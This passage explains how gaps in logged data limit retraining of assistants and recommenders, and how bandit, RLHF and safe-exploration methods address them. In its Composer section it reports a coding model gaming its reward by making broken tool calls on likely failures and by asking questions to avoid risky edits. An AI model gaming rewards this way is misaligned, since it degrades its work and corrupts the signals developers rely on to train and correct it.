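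However, the propensity of an exact text is useless for weighting. Even if the model had an effective choice of only 1.2 tokens at each step, a typical answer of 200 tokens would have a probability of about one in 7 × 10¹⁵, and no other policy would be likely to produce the same text. The developer has to group answers, for example into brief and long ones, and can estimate each group's propensity by sampling a thousand answers to the same request and counting how many fall into each group. Weighting by group measures how people react to brief answers as the model currently writes them. If those are mostly curt refusals or unfinished advice, the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a good brief answer.

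Comparisons have an advantage when one person judges both answers, because differences in how generously people rate cancel out. But if a model answers at length 98.5% of the time, as in the row for η = 1, only 3% of independently drawn pairs would contain one brief answer and one long one.

### Choosing informative comparisons

Random sampling can take a very long time to produce a useful pair. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite a result by Xie and colleagues that the number of comparisons a passive learner needs can grow exponentially with η. Several groups have therefore added deliberate exploration to preference training.

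Asghari and colleagues tested this most extensively. They started with Gemma, a model with nine billion parameters, and used 200,000 varied prompts for training. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices, played the part of the human raters. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The current model writes 16 answers.
2. A hundred small networks, attached to the reward model, each predict which answer a rater would choose in every possible pair. The networks start from different random values, so they tend to agree where past choices have settled the matter and disagree elsewhere.
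3. The method sends the rater the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. After every 64 choices, it updates the reward model, the small networks and the language model.

The chosen pairs tend to differ in substance. In one example, the model wrote several answers when asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the least was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

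With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional training on 200,000 choices between answers from the initial model. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted curves that a million choices would match a billion, a thousandfold gain, but they did not train at that scale. Exploration explains only part of the measured tenfold gain, because the new method also updates the model continuously, while the conventional one uses a fixed set of comparisons. Continuous updating with randomly chosen pairs also beat the conventional method, though by less.

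The method can choose only among the 16 answers that the model samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 appears in about 15% of such sets, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000 appears in fewer than 0.1% of them. Choosing pairs well therefore makes better use of the variety in the samples but adds little to it.

#### Bonuses for neglected answers

Other methods change what the model writes by favouring answers that past comparisons covered poorly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair of answers by a vector ψ, the difference between the two answers' features. They add up past pairs in a matrix V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, and give a new pair an uncertainty score proportional to

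√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

Suppose answers have two features, length and cheerfulness, and 100 past pairs differed by one unit in length but were equally cheerful. With λ = 1, a new pair that differs only by one unit in length scores 1/√101, or about 0.1, while one that differs only by one unit in cheerfulness scores 1. The bonus pushes training towards cheerfulness, which people have never had a chance to compare. In the actual method, the features come from the language model's internal representation of each answer.

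The team ran three rounds of training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, with another model as the rater. Their method scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 36.1 for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method without an exploration bonus, and 40.1 for the best rival method with one. The comparisons collected with their method also covered more directions in the feature space, with a coverage measure of 0.81 against 0.73 for DPO. Doubling the weight on the exploration bonus lowered performance.

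The same experiments cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' use of answers from the reference model. When Zhang and colleagues paired such answers with answers from the previous version, the final model did worse than when both answers came from the current version. They suggest that these pairs are often too easy to judge, so the model learns little from the comparison. Answers from the reference model preserve the variety that the theory requires, but they may waste raters' effort once the trained model is clearly better.

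A badly designed bonus may not encourage exploration at all. Some earlier proposals favour reward models under which the best penalized policy would get a high score. Li and colleagues prove that, with the KL penalty, this bonus leaves the trained policy unchanged. The solution above shows why, since adding the same constant to every answer's reward raises that score without changing people's predicted choices or the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Practical versions of these methods had worked better than the theory implies because their approximations changed the bonus.

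The corrected version, called the general exploratory bonus, gives a larger push to low-probability answers. With the KL penalty, it raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0% for a Mistral model, and from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0% for Llama-3. The models sampled more answers that the reference model rarely gives, but the variety of wording barely changed.

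The gains were larger on mathematics problems that the starting model seldom solved. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that the model got right within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Given 16 attempts at each test problem, a model trained without the bonus solved 23% of problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition, and three models trained with it solved 28–29%. Exploration is unusually easy here because a program can check every attempt, whereas a developer can learn whether a brief answer would have suited someone deciding on a job in another city only from that person's reaction.

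## How the gap changes as a system is retrained on its own logs

Most developers release a version of an assistant, train the next one partly on its log, and repeat the process. A gap in the first log may then close, stay the same, or widen, depending on how each version chooses its answers and whether people change in the meantime.

### How options disappear from the record

Let Sₜ(x) be the set of options that version t might choose in context x. If the developer limits version t + 1 to options that appear in version t's log, then

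Sₜ₊₁(x) ⊆ {options that version t logged in x} ⊆ Sₜ(x).

Each version's set of recorded options lies inside the previous version's, so options can drop out of the record but never return. If the versions also run without randomness, each takes only one option in each context, so all the others drop out at once.

Suppose the first version of the assistant chose at random among four ways to answer a personal question: a brief answer, a long one, a list of pros and cons, or a question about the user's circumstances. Long answers did best, so the second version always gives those. Its log therefore contains only long answers, and a developer who builds the third version from that log alone can't compare them with the alternatives. Later developers who rely on each new version's log have the same problem. If the list of pros and cons lost only because of an unlucky sample, none of them will be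 able to discover the mistake.

Random choice slows this process but doesn't reverse it. If every version gives a list of pros and cons 1% of the time, and each log covers 200 personal questions, the chance that a log contains no such list is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. After ten updates, the chance that the option is still on record is 24%, however much users like it. With 1,000 questions per log, it would almost certainly remain on record.

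Forbidding options that the old policy never chose, one of the remedies Sachdeva and colleagues tested, meets the condition of this argument exactly. The condition does not hold under some other practices. A developer who keeps every log still has the first version's data on all four styles, although those data describe earlier users and earlier writing. A new design can introduce options that no log contains. A language model that samples from its full distribution never rules an answer out completely, as the previous section explained.

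### Caution that works for a single update

Developers have good reason to avoid options with little data, because such options can score well by chance. Suppose 20 rarely tried options each satisfy 60% of users, and the log contains ten reactions to each. The chance that at least one of them satisfies nine or more of its ten users is 61%. A developer who picked the option with the highest average would therefore often choose one of these over an option known to satisfy 80%.

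The standard protection is pessimism, the scoring rule from an earlier section that subtracts a margin from each option's average. With n reactions and a margin of √(1.5/n), the true satisfaction rate falls below the score at most 5% of the time.

| Answer to a personal question | Reactions | Share satisfied | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10,000 | 80% | 79% |
| Brief | 10 | 90% | 51% |

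*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed datasets, gives the guarantee behind this method. Let R(a) be an option's true value, R⁻(a) its lower bound, â the option with the highest lower bound and a\* the best option. If the bounds are correct, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a\*), and therefore

R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − R⁻(a\*).

The developer loses at most the amount by which the bound understates the best option. The same inequality holds with any other option in place of a\*, so the developer's choice can't be much worse than any option with plenty of data. In the table, the choice comes within a point or two of long answers.

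But the pessimistic assistant then gives only long answers, so its next log adds no reactions to brief ones, and the total stays at ten. If brief answers really satisfy 90% of people, about 120 reactions would typically be enough to raise their lower bound above 79%, but the assistant never collects them. The guarantee remains true at every update but becomes weaker each time. Once the log contains only long answers, the guarantee is only that the new assistant will be about as good as the old one.

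The survey describes pessimism as staying within the current data and optimism as leaving them. Pessimism can therefore suit a system that learns from one dataset and then stops, but be wrong for one that keeps learning. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systems trained pessimistically on a fixed dataset often improve less than expected once they start learning from live experience, partly because their earlier training makes them explore less. The paper's method, HiP3, keeps several policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them as new data arrive.

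Language models can also narrow under training that isn't explicitly pessimistic. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied models that practise on problems with checkable answers and learn from their own successes. They compared trained models with the originals on thousands of questions, allowing roughly 1,000 to 16,000 attempts on most of them. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Because both models solve certain questions only rarely, chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers.

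The loss is easy to miss because the trained models do better on the first attempt. On a leg-counting task, one trained model answered 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and the trained model 30%. Wu and colleagues stress that the lost solutions are still possible but have become too rare to observe. The narrowing may also depend on the training method. In a comparison that used another model and one set of problems, fine-tuning on examples maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

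### A code editor that learns when to stay silent

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company retrains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject.

In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

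0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Tab can misjudge p in either direction, but the log corrects only one of these errors.

| Tab's estimate of p | True p | What Tab does | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
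| 40% | 10% | Shows the suggestion | Nine rejections in ten |
| 10% | 40% | Shows nothing | A reward of 0 |

In the first case, the rejections soon lower the estimate. In the second, Tab forgoes an average reward of 0.15 per request, and the mistake can't be detected from the log. If Tab always acted on its estimates, it would stop showing overrated suggestions but keep withholding underrated ones, so each update would tend to make it show fewer suggestions than it should.

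Tab's own randomness partly offsets this. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose Tab shows a certain suggestion with probability s = σ(z), where z is a score that training adjusts. The average reward is s(p − 0.25), and its slope with respect to z is

s(1 − s)(p − 0.25).

When p is 40%, the slope is positive for any s between 0 and 1, so training pushes Tab towards showing the suggestion. But the slope is 25 times smaller at s = 1% than at s = 50%, and it is zero at s = 0, so training is slow to correct Tab when it rarely shows the suggestion and can't correct it when it never does.

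Tab's large number of users helps it recover hidden suggestions. The method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can compute the next update. Each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests. If a situation arises once in a million requests and Tab shows the right suggestion 1% of the time, users will see that suggestion about once every three or four cycles. Accepted suggestions in one file may also make similar suggestions more likely in another. Jackson and colleagues don't report how random Tab's choices are, so it is hard to judge how many hidden suggestions Tab recovers.

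The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would be almost unchanged, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. Users might have accepted none of the 210 missing suggestions, or they might have accepted 60 of them, with improvements to the other suggestions making up the difference. Both accounts fit the published figures. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions in either case, but only the first would mean that Tab withholds the right suggestions.

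A strict filter leaves even less data to learn from. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. A rejection could therefore help suppress the next suggestion, and if that suggestion was better, the logs would contain no evidence of it.

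### Questions as a way to avoid a bad score

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor (March 2026), reports that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

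Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards during training. It uses tools, such as a command that reads a file, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second problem is closer to the assistant's missing answers. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were presumably useful, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking a worse choice than a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

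If this had continued, the log would have held fewer and fewer reactions to difficult edits, including edits that users would have kept. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Any developer can make a similar check just by counting how often the system takes each option. But the falling rate alone isn't enough to tell how many of the avoided edits would have been good.

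### What exploratory logs add over months

Ordinary A/B tests of recommender systems often find that exploration has no benefit or does slight harm. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In a standard test, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system, but both versions draw on the same videos and usually learn from the same log. If exploration for one group uncovers a good video, the other group gets it too. Only the exploring group sees the weaker recommendations that exploration brings in the short term, while both groups share the benefit.

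Su and colleagues split both the users and the training data into two groups in experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms. One recommender collected its log in the usual way, while the other sometimes favoured videos whose appeal was uncertain. The team then trained a model on each log and served recommendations from both without further exploration, so that only the training data differed. The model trained on the exploratory log satisfied users more, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

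This is direct evidence that a log without experiments can limit how well later versions perform. The comparison doesn't measure how much exploration worsened the experience of the users who produced the data. New videos constantly arrive on the platform, so a system that never explores keeps developing new gaps. For an assistant choosing among a few fixed styles of answer, the advantage of exploration might stop growing once the log covered them all.

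A second experiment divided the videos between the two groups, so that neither group could benefit from the other's discoveries. The exploring version reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the exploring group reached each of several levels of popularity, from 10,000 to ten million further positive reactions, so viewers did like many of the hidden videos.

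The team also hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. A developer who tested a narrower range of options for only a few days could therefore underestimate the harm.

### When a late experiment measures something else

Retraining doesn't by itself make a gap in the log permanent. If 20 versions in a row have answered personal questions at length, a developer can still give brief answers to 100 randomly chosen people and estimate the share who are satisfied, with a standard error of no more than five percentage points. The experiment would be as informative then as after the first version.

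But it measures how people react now, after they have received one kind of answer for a long time. If the developer finds that brief answers satisfy 70% of people seeking advice, at least three different histories could have produced that result.

| What happened | Before the first version | First week of brief answers | After three months of brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never changed | 70% | 70% | 70% |
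| People got used to long answers, but can readjust | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| People got used to long answers for good | 85% | 70% | 70% |

A week-long trial can't tell these cases apart. A three-month trial identifies the second, but no later experiment on the same people can tell the first from the third. The developer would need evidence from before the change, or from people who haven't had the same experience. New users could help, unless they have formed the same habits with another assistant.

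A person's reaction depends on both the current answer and the history of earlier answers. By randomizing the current answer, a developer can learn how people with one history react to answers the system would not otherwise have given. To learn about other histories, the developer has to answer different people differently for months.

#### Models of changing interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses what happens when recommendations change people's interests. In its simulations, a person with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability σ(μ). For some items, each click raises μ slightly and each showing without a click lowers it. At μ = 0, the person clicks half the time, so the two effects balance on average. If a few chance clicks raise μ to 1, the probability of a click becomes 73%, and further showings tend to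 raise μ again.

In simulations of systems that repeatedly chose five items to show a user, greedy systems with perfect information about the user's interests changed those interests faster than standard exploring algorithms did. Random choice changed them most slowly. A more accurate system can therefore do more to create the preferences it later records.

In this model, exploration usually slows the drift, but it can also accelerate it by helping the system find which interests are easiest to reinforce. If the system keeps showing the same items, interests eventually become extreme even when it chooses among those items at random. A steady supply of new items can prevent this if the system limits how often it shows each one.

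These conclusions depend on reinforcement having no natural limit. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found that random fluctuations in interest don't stop the process, but occasional resets do, where people lose interest and return to where they began. In their formula, with an average change of 0.005 per showing, a reset once in every 100 showings keeps the average interest below about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. With a reset once in 1,000 showings, the limit is about 5, or a chance above 99%. Neither paper measured how real people's interests change, so the models show only what could make adaptation permanent.

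#### Conversations before and after an update

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a similar loop for beliefs. People learn from a language model, and developers train the model on what people say, while each side treats the other as an independent source. Suppose the model becomes one unit more confident in a claim. If each of N − 1 users adopts a fraction λ₂ of that confidence, and the model learns a fraction λ₁ from each of them, then

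(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units come back to it. With 100 users and both fractions at 0.1, exactly one unit returns. Above that level, the loop amplifies confidence faster than new evidence can correct it, and early errors become permanent. Independent fact-checking would weaken the loop, as would users who trust the model less.

Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety rose among GPT-3.5 users while it fell among GPT-4 users. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence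 preliminary, since something else may have changed at about the same time as the models.

### How users' habits settle

There is more evidence on how people phrase their requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzes about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 WildChat users. It separates the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "can you" or "please", and counts how many distinct kinds of each a person used.

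People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wording. According to the formulas Zhu and colleagues fitted, the average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task after 20 sessions, but only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of that variety in phrasing appeared in the first five sessions. Users also settled on different habits, so they weren't all discovering one best way to ask.

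This matters because varied requests can sometimes take the place of experiments, as an earlier section explained. New tasks keep arriving, which suggests that much of this variety persists, but variety in wording may not. Most of the evidence about how the assistant should respond to unusual wording may come from people's first few sessions.

Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. The ratios ranged from about 6 to 49 for the 13 words and phrases in the study, compared with about 2 for a comma or the letter "b", which have no particular social meaning.

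These ratios don't show that early sessions create habits. Suppose habits never change, and a tenth of people write "please" in 30% of their sessions and the rest in 1%. Most people who use it early will belong to that tenth, so early users would write it in 20% of later sessions and the others in 1.6%, a ratio of about 13.

Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each person a baseline tendency to use a word. Early use was still strongly associated with later use. But each person's early use is fixed, like the baseline, so the model can separate the two only by assuming that they are otherwise unrelated. In the example with the polite tenth, they are closely related. The researchers draw no causal conclusion.

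The same caution applies to another of their findings, that people whose early requests varied more kept using the service longer. Trying different approaches may have helped them find uses for it, or people with more uses for it may have had more reason to vary their requests. Either way, the logs of a mature product overrepresent these people.

WildChat contains no ratings, so the study can't show whether people settled on a phrasing because it worked well or because they never discovered a better one. The study also doesn't directly measure which answers people prefer. Someone could keep the same opening phrase for years and still welcome a different kind of reply.

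Some evidence suggests that the habits themselves can change. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their last few messages to GPT-3.5 were much alike, but their first few to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's early messages differ from one another. They chose when to switch, however, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. If the new model did prompt them to experiment, the weeks after a major release would be a good time for a developer to offer unfamiliar kinds of answer.

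## What safe experiments cost and what they reveal

A developer can collect data on an option missing from the log by occasionally trying it. Suppose an assistant that normally answers requests for advice at length gives brief answers to a random 1% of a million such requests. If the 10,000 brief answers satisfy 60% of the people who get them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. Long answers would have satisfied 80%, so the experiment leaves about 2,000 fewer users satisfied, out of the 800,000 who would have been satisfied without it.

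A difference this large is detectable long before the experiment ends. After 200 brief answers, the standard error is 3.5 points and 40 fewer users have been satisfied. To detect a one-point difference with the same confidence, the developer would need about 400 times as many trials, or 80,000. Each trial would lose a twentieth as many satisfied users on average, so the total loss would be about 800.

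Estimates become less precise when the developer wants more than an overall average. If 10,000 trials are split evenly among 100 kinds of request, each kind gets 100 trials and its estimate has a standard error of five points. A person who makes 200 requests gets two brief answers on average, and 13% of such people get none. The developer can learn almost nothing about a person's taste from two reactions. Estimating it with a standard error of ten points would take about 25 trials, an eighth of the person's requests.

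Rare harms are even harder to detect. If one in 10,000 brief answers omits a vital warning, there is a 37% chance that the experiment contains no such case. A developer who saw none could rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 cases in a million requests.

### Where to spend the trials

Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy gives the most accurate estimate of a target policy's value from n observations. For yes-or-no reactions and inverse propensity weighting, the variance in a single context is

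(1/n) × [Σₐ π(a)² m(a) / π₀(a) − V(π)²],

where m(a) is the share of users whom option a satisfies. Only the sum depends on the logging policy π₀. It is smallest when

π₀(a) ∝ π(a) × √m(a).

A satisfied user adds their full weight to the weighted total and a dissatisfied user adds zero, so most of the noise comes from satisfied users with large weights. The log should therefore include more of the options that the target policy uses often and that people tend to like.

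In one of their examples, option A satisfies 90% of users, option B satisfies 10%, and the target policy uses B 90% of the time. The formula gives a log in which A is used 25% of the time. The table compares this design with others by the number of observations needed to reduce the standard error to one percentage point, calculated with the variance formula.

| Share of users who get A | Satisfied during the experiment | Observations needed | Satisfied users lost, compared with A for everyone |
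|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the target policy itself) | 18% | 1,476 | 1,063 |
| 25% (the formula) | 30% | 1,116 | 670 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,476 | 590 |
| 90% | 82% | 7,876 | 630 |
| 99% | 89% | 80,767 | 646 |

The formula's design is more accurate than running the target policy and satisfies more people. Douglas and colleagues prove that it never does worse on either measure. The last three rows show that giving B to 1% of users instead of half multiplies the observations needed by 55 but hardly changes the total loss. A low rate of experimentation spreads about the same loss over more people and a longer time.

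The formula requires knowledge that developers often lack. If they know the target policy but nothing about the rewards, running the target policy minimizes the worst possible error. Running it is also the most accurate design whenever the target policy is deterministic. For example, the best data for judging an always-brief assistant would come from answering everyone briefly, which is the riskiest choice. Developers considering several target policies can replace π(a) with the root mean square of those policies' probabilities. If they know neither the policy nor the rewards, choosing uniformly among all options is the safest design statistically.

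Uniform choice wastes most observations when there are many options. In the simulation described earlier, 1,000 well-chosen observations matched 100,000 uniform ones, of which only about 100 fell on the ten items that the target policy used. This advantage depends on knowing roughly beforehand which items are good. When reward estimates are noisy, Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each one a fraction ε²/(ε² + σ²) of the way towards the average, where ε² is the variance of the errors and σ² is the true variance between options. If the two variances are equal, each estimate moves halfway.

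Accuracy for one purpose can also conflict with positivity. In another simulation, with 100,000 options and 1,000 observations, the target policy used 200 options. The best design that drew equally from a shortlist used only 181. Its mean squared error was about 50 times lower than that of the best design from a family that gave every option some chance, but its log contained no data on more than 99.8% of the options.

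### Experimenting within a safety limit

Developers may want to set a limit on lost reward before they start an experiment. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) require the logging policy to earn at least a fraction α of the current policy's average reward, whatever the true rewards are. The logging policy must therefore give each option at least α times its current probability, because that option might be the only one people like.

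A common way to meet such a limit is to follow the current policy most of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random among all the options. Zhu and Kveton show, using an example where α is 0.8, that this method can waste part of the allowance.

| Design | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Mixed with uniform choice | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
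| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

Both designs cut option 3 to 48%, the lowest share allowed. Mixing gives some of the freed probability to option 2, which already had plenty of data. Water-filling scales every probability down to 80% of its current value and gives the freed 20% to the rarest options first, until their probabilities are equal. The least-tried option therefore gets 27% more trials than under mixing, with the same guarantee.

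This improvement disappears for an assistant that always takes its top-rated option. All the alternatives start at zero probability, so uniform mixing already divides the freed probability equally among them. With two answer lengths and α = 0.99, both designs give brief answers 1% of the time. Water-filling is more useful for a system that already varies its choices unevenly, as a language model does.

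The limit is strict because it allows for the possibility that nobody likes the alternative. Suppose earlier evidence shows that brief answers satisfy at least 60% of advice-seekers, compared with 80% for long ones. The developer could then give brief answers 4% of the time, since 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.792, which is exactly 99% of 0.8. A small pilot or a paid study that provides such evidence can therefore be worth running, since it quadruples the size of the experiment that the limit allows.

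Comparing two policies takes less data than learning about every option. In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) recommend trying each option in proportion to the difference between its probabilities under the two policies. If the current policy uses three options 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the new one uses them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time, the third option doesn't affect which policy is better. Without a safety limit, the experiment should divide its trials equally between the first two. If it must earn at least 80% of the current policy's reward, the best split is 32%, 28% and 40%. This split has 27% less variance, by the measure Wan and colleagues minimize, than following the current policy 80% of the time and the new one 20%.

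The same reasoning applies to a choice between the original assistant and one that always answers briefly. Both answer factual questions briefly, so testing a long answer to a factual question would not help choose between them.

### When safety and learning conflict

Sometimes the option that needs the most trials is also the most dangerous. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) constructs such a case with three options. Each use of an option earns a reward and a separate safety score. The total safety score must stay within a fraction α of what a known default option would have earned.

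| Option | Average safety score | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| Third | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose α is 0.1 and the target policy uses all three options equally. Because the third option's rewards vary so much, the most accurate experiment would use it 89% of the time. A safe experiment can use it at most 25% of the time, even if every other trial goes to the second option to build up the safety score. The safe experiment would need more than three times as many observations to be equally accurate.

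Mukherjee and colleagues prove that no safe method can avoid this kind of loss, even if it knows the variances in advance. Without the limit, good methods can get within about n^(−3/2) of the best possible error after n observations. In this problem, a safe method closes that gap more slowly. The third option still gets some trials, so its value remains identifiable, but learning it takes longer. In less extreme problems, a simple rule works well: experiment while the total safety score is above the limit, and return to the default when it falls below.

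#### Actions that cannot be undone

In all the calculations so far, a bad trial causes a small loss and the system then carries on as before. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents whose actions may have irreversible results. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as is still possible from the position it has reached.

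They prove that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after n attempts. Its experience would be equally consistent with a world in which attempt n + 1 leads to the highest possible reward forever, and in that world it would always earn less than it could. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about two worlds with identical logs, except that here the agent must perform well in both worlds.

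Suppose each attempt at the course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. With probability 1, the agent therefore either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem covers any other event the agent could cause, provided the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever.

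The theorem means that developers can't demand both safety and an assistant that finds the best option in every conceivable world. They don't ask for the latter, so the theorem is no argument against ordinary trials of answer length. It can also be best to stop testing. In another example from the paper, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, an immediate test is worth 0.5875, which is more than the safe action's 0.5. After a failed test at step 100, there is a 99% chance that the date never comes, and another test is worth at most 0.46. The agent is right to stop, although it will then never find out whether the second action has started to earn 1.

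Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be human. The agent hands over control when it expects to learn a lot by watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. An assistant could learn in a similar way from advisers who sometimes write the answer themselves. It would then get data on any kind of answer the advisers were willing to give, but no others.

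Developers should exclude some options from every experiment, such as telling someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor. This deliberately leaves the value of those options unidentified, but little is lost, because overlap matters only for policies that would use them, and medical evidence is a better guide to the harm than users' satisfaction. However, a ban that is too broad, such as refusing every question about medicines, also rules out harmless answers. Recording which options are banned, and why, would let later developers distinguish deliberate gaps from accidental ones caused by cautious deployment.

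### Asking people instead of experimenting on them

Developers can learn about an alternative without giving it to any user as the only answer, but each method of doing this replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

| Method | Cost to users | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers side by side | Time to read both | People would react to each answer on its own as their choice suggests |
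| A clarifying question | Time to reply | People have a preference and can describe it |
| A paid panel | None | Participants react like people with a real problem |
| Simulated users | None | A model can predict reactions that no log contains |

Showing two answers protects the user, who can still use the better one. *When and How to Ask* (2026), on systems that recommend products in conversation, notes that choices among several items have proved useful for modelling preferences. But as an earlier section explained, choices alone don't reveal the overall level of satisfaction. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) finds the same limit when users rank several objectives, so it doesn't rely on rankings alone. Showing answers side by side may also change the user's judgment. For example, a brief answer may look careless only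 because a longer one is next to it.

A question can provide evidence about one person, which scattered trials can't. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives a model sample questions to ask before it helps with a task, including one about how much detail the user wants on a scale from 1 to 5. An honest reply to that question probably reveals more about the user's preference than two brief answers scattered among 200 requests.

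#### Preferences that people have not formed

People can't always state a preference when asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. They gave a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether participants would have kept the same preference after wearing the sweater.

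If the assistant has always withheld an option, it may have to show users an example before asking about it, which brings back part of the downside that asking was meant to avoid.

Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping benchmark with simulated users who form preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it was given complete preferences from the start. When it had to draw the preferences out in five turns of conversation, the simulated user ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, but asking more was not enough because questions alone can't help users with features they don't understand.

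#### How well models ask

Other tests find that models miss much of what users leave unsaid. On *AcCoRD*, the best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a simulated user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Telling the models to reason about their uncertainty didn't improve the results. In the hardest category of *ProactBench* (2026), none of 16 models noticed an unstated need in more than 37% of tests. *ProactBench* attributes this to the models' default behaviour rather than a limit on their ability, so training might correct it. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

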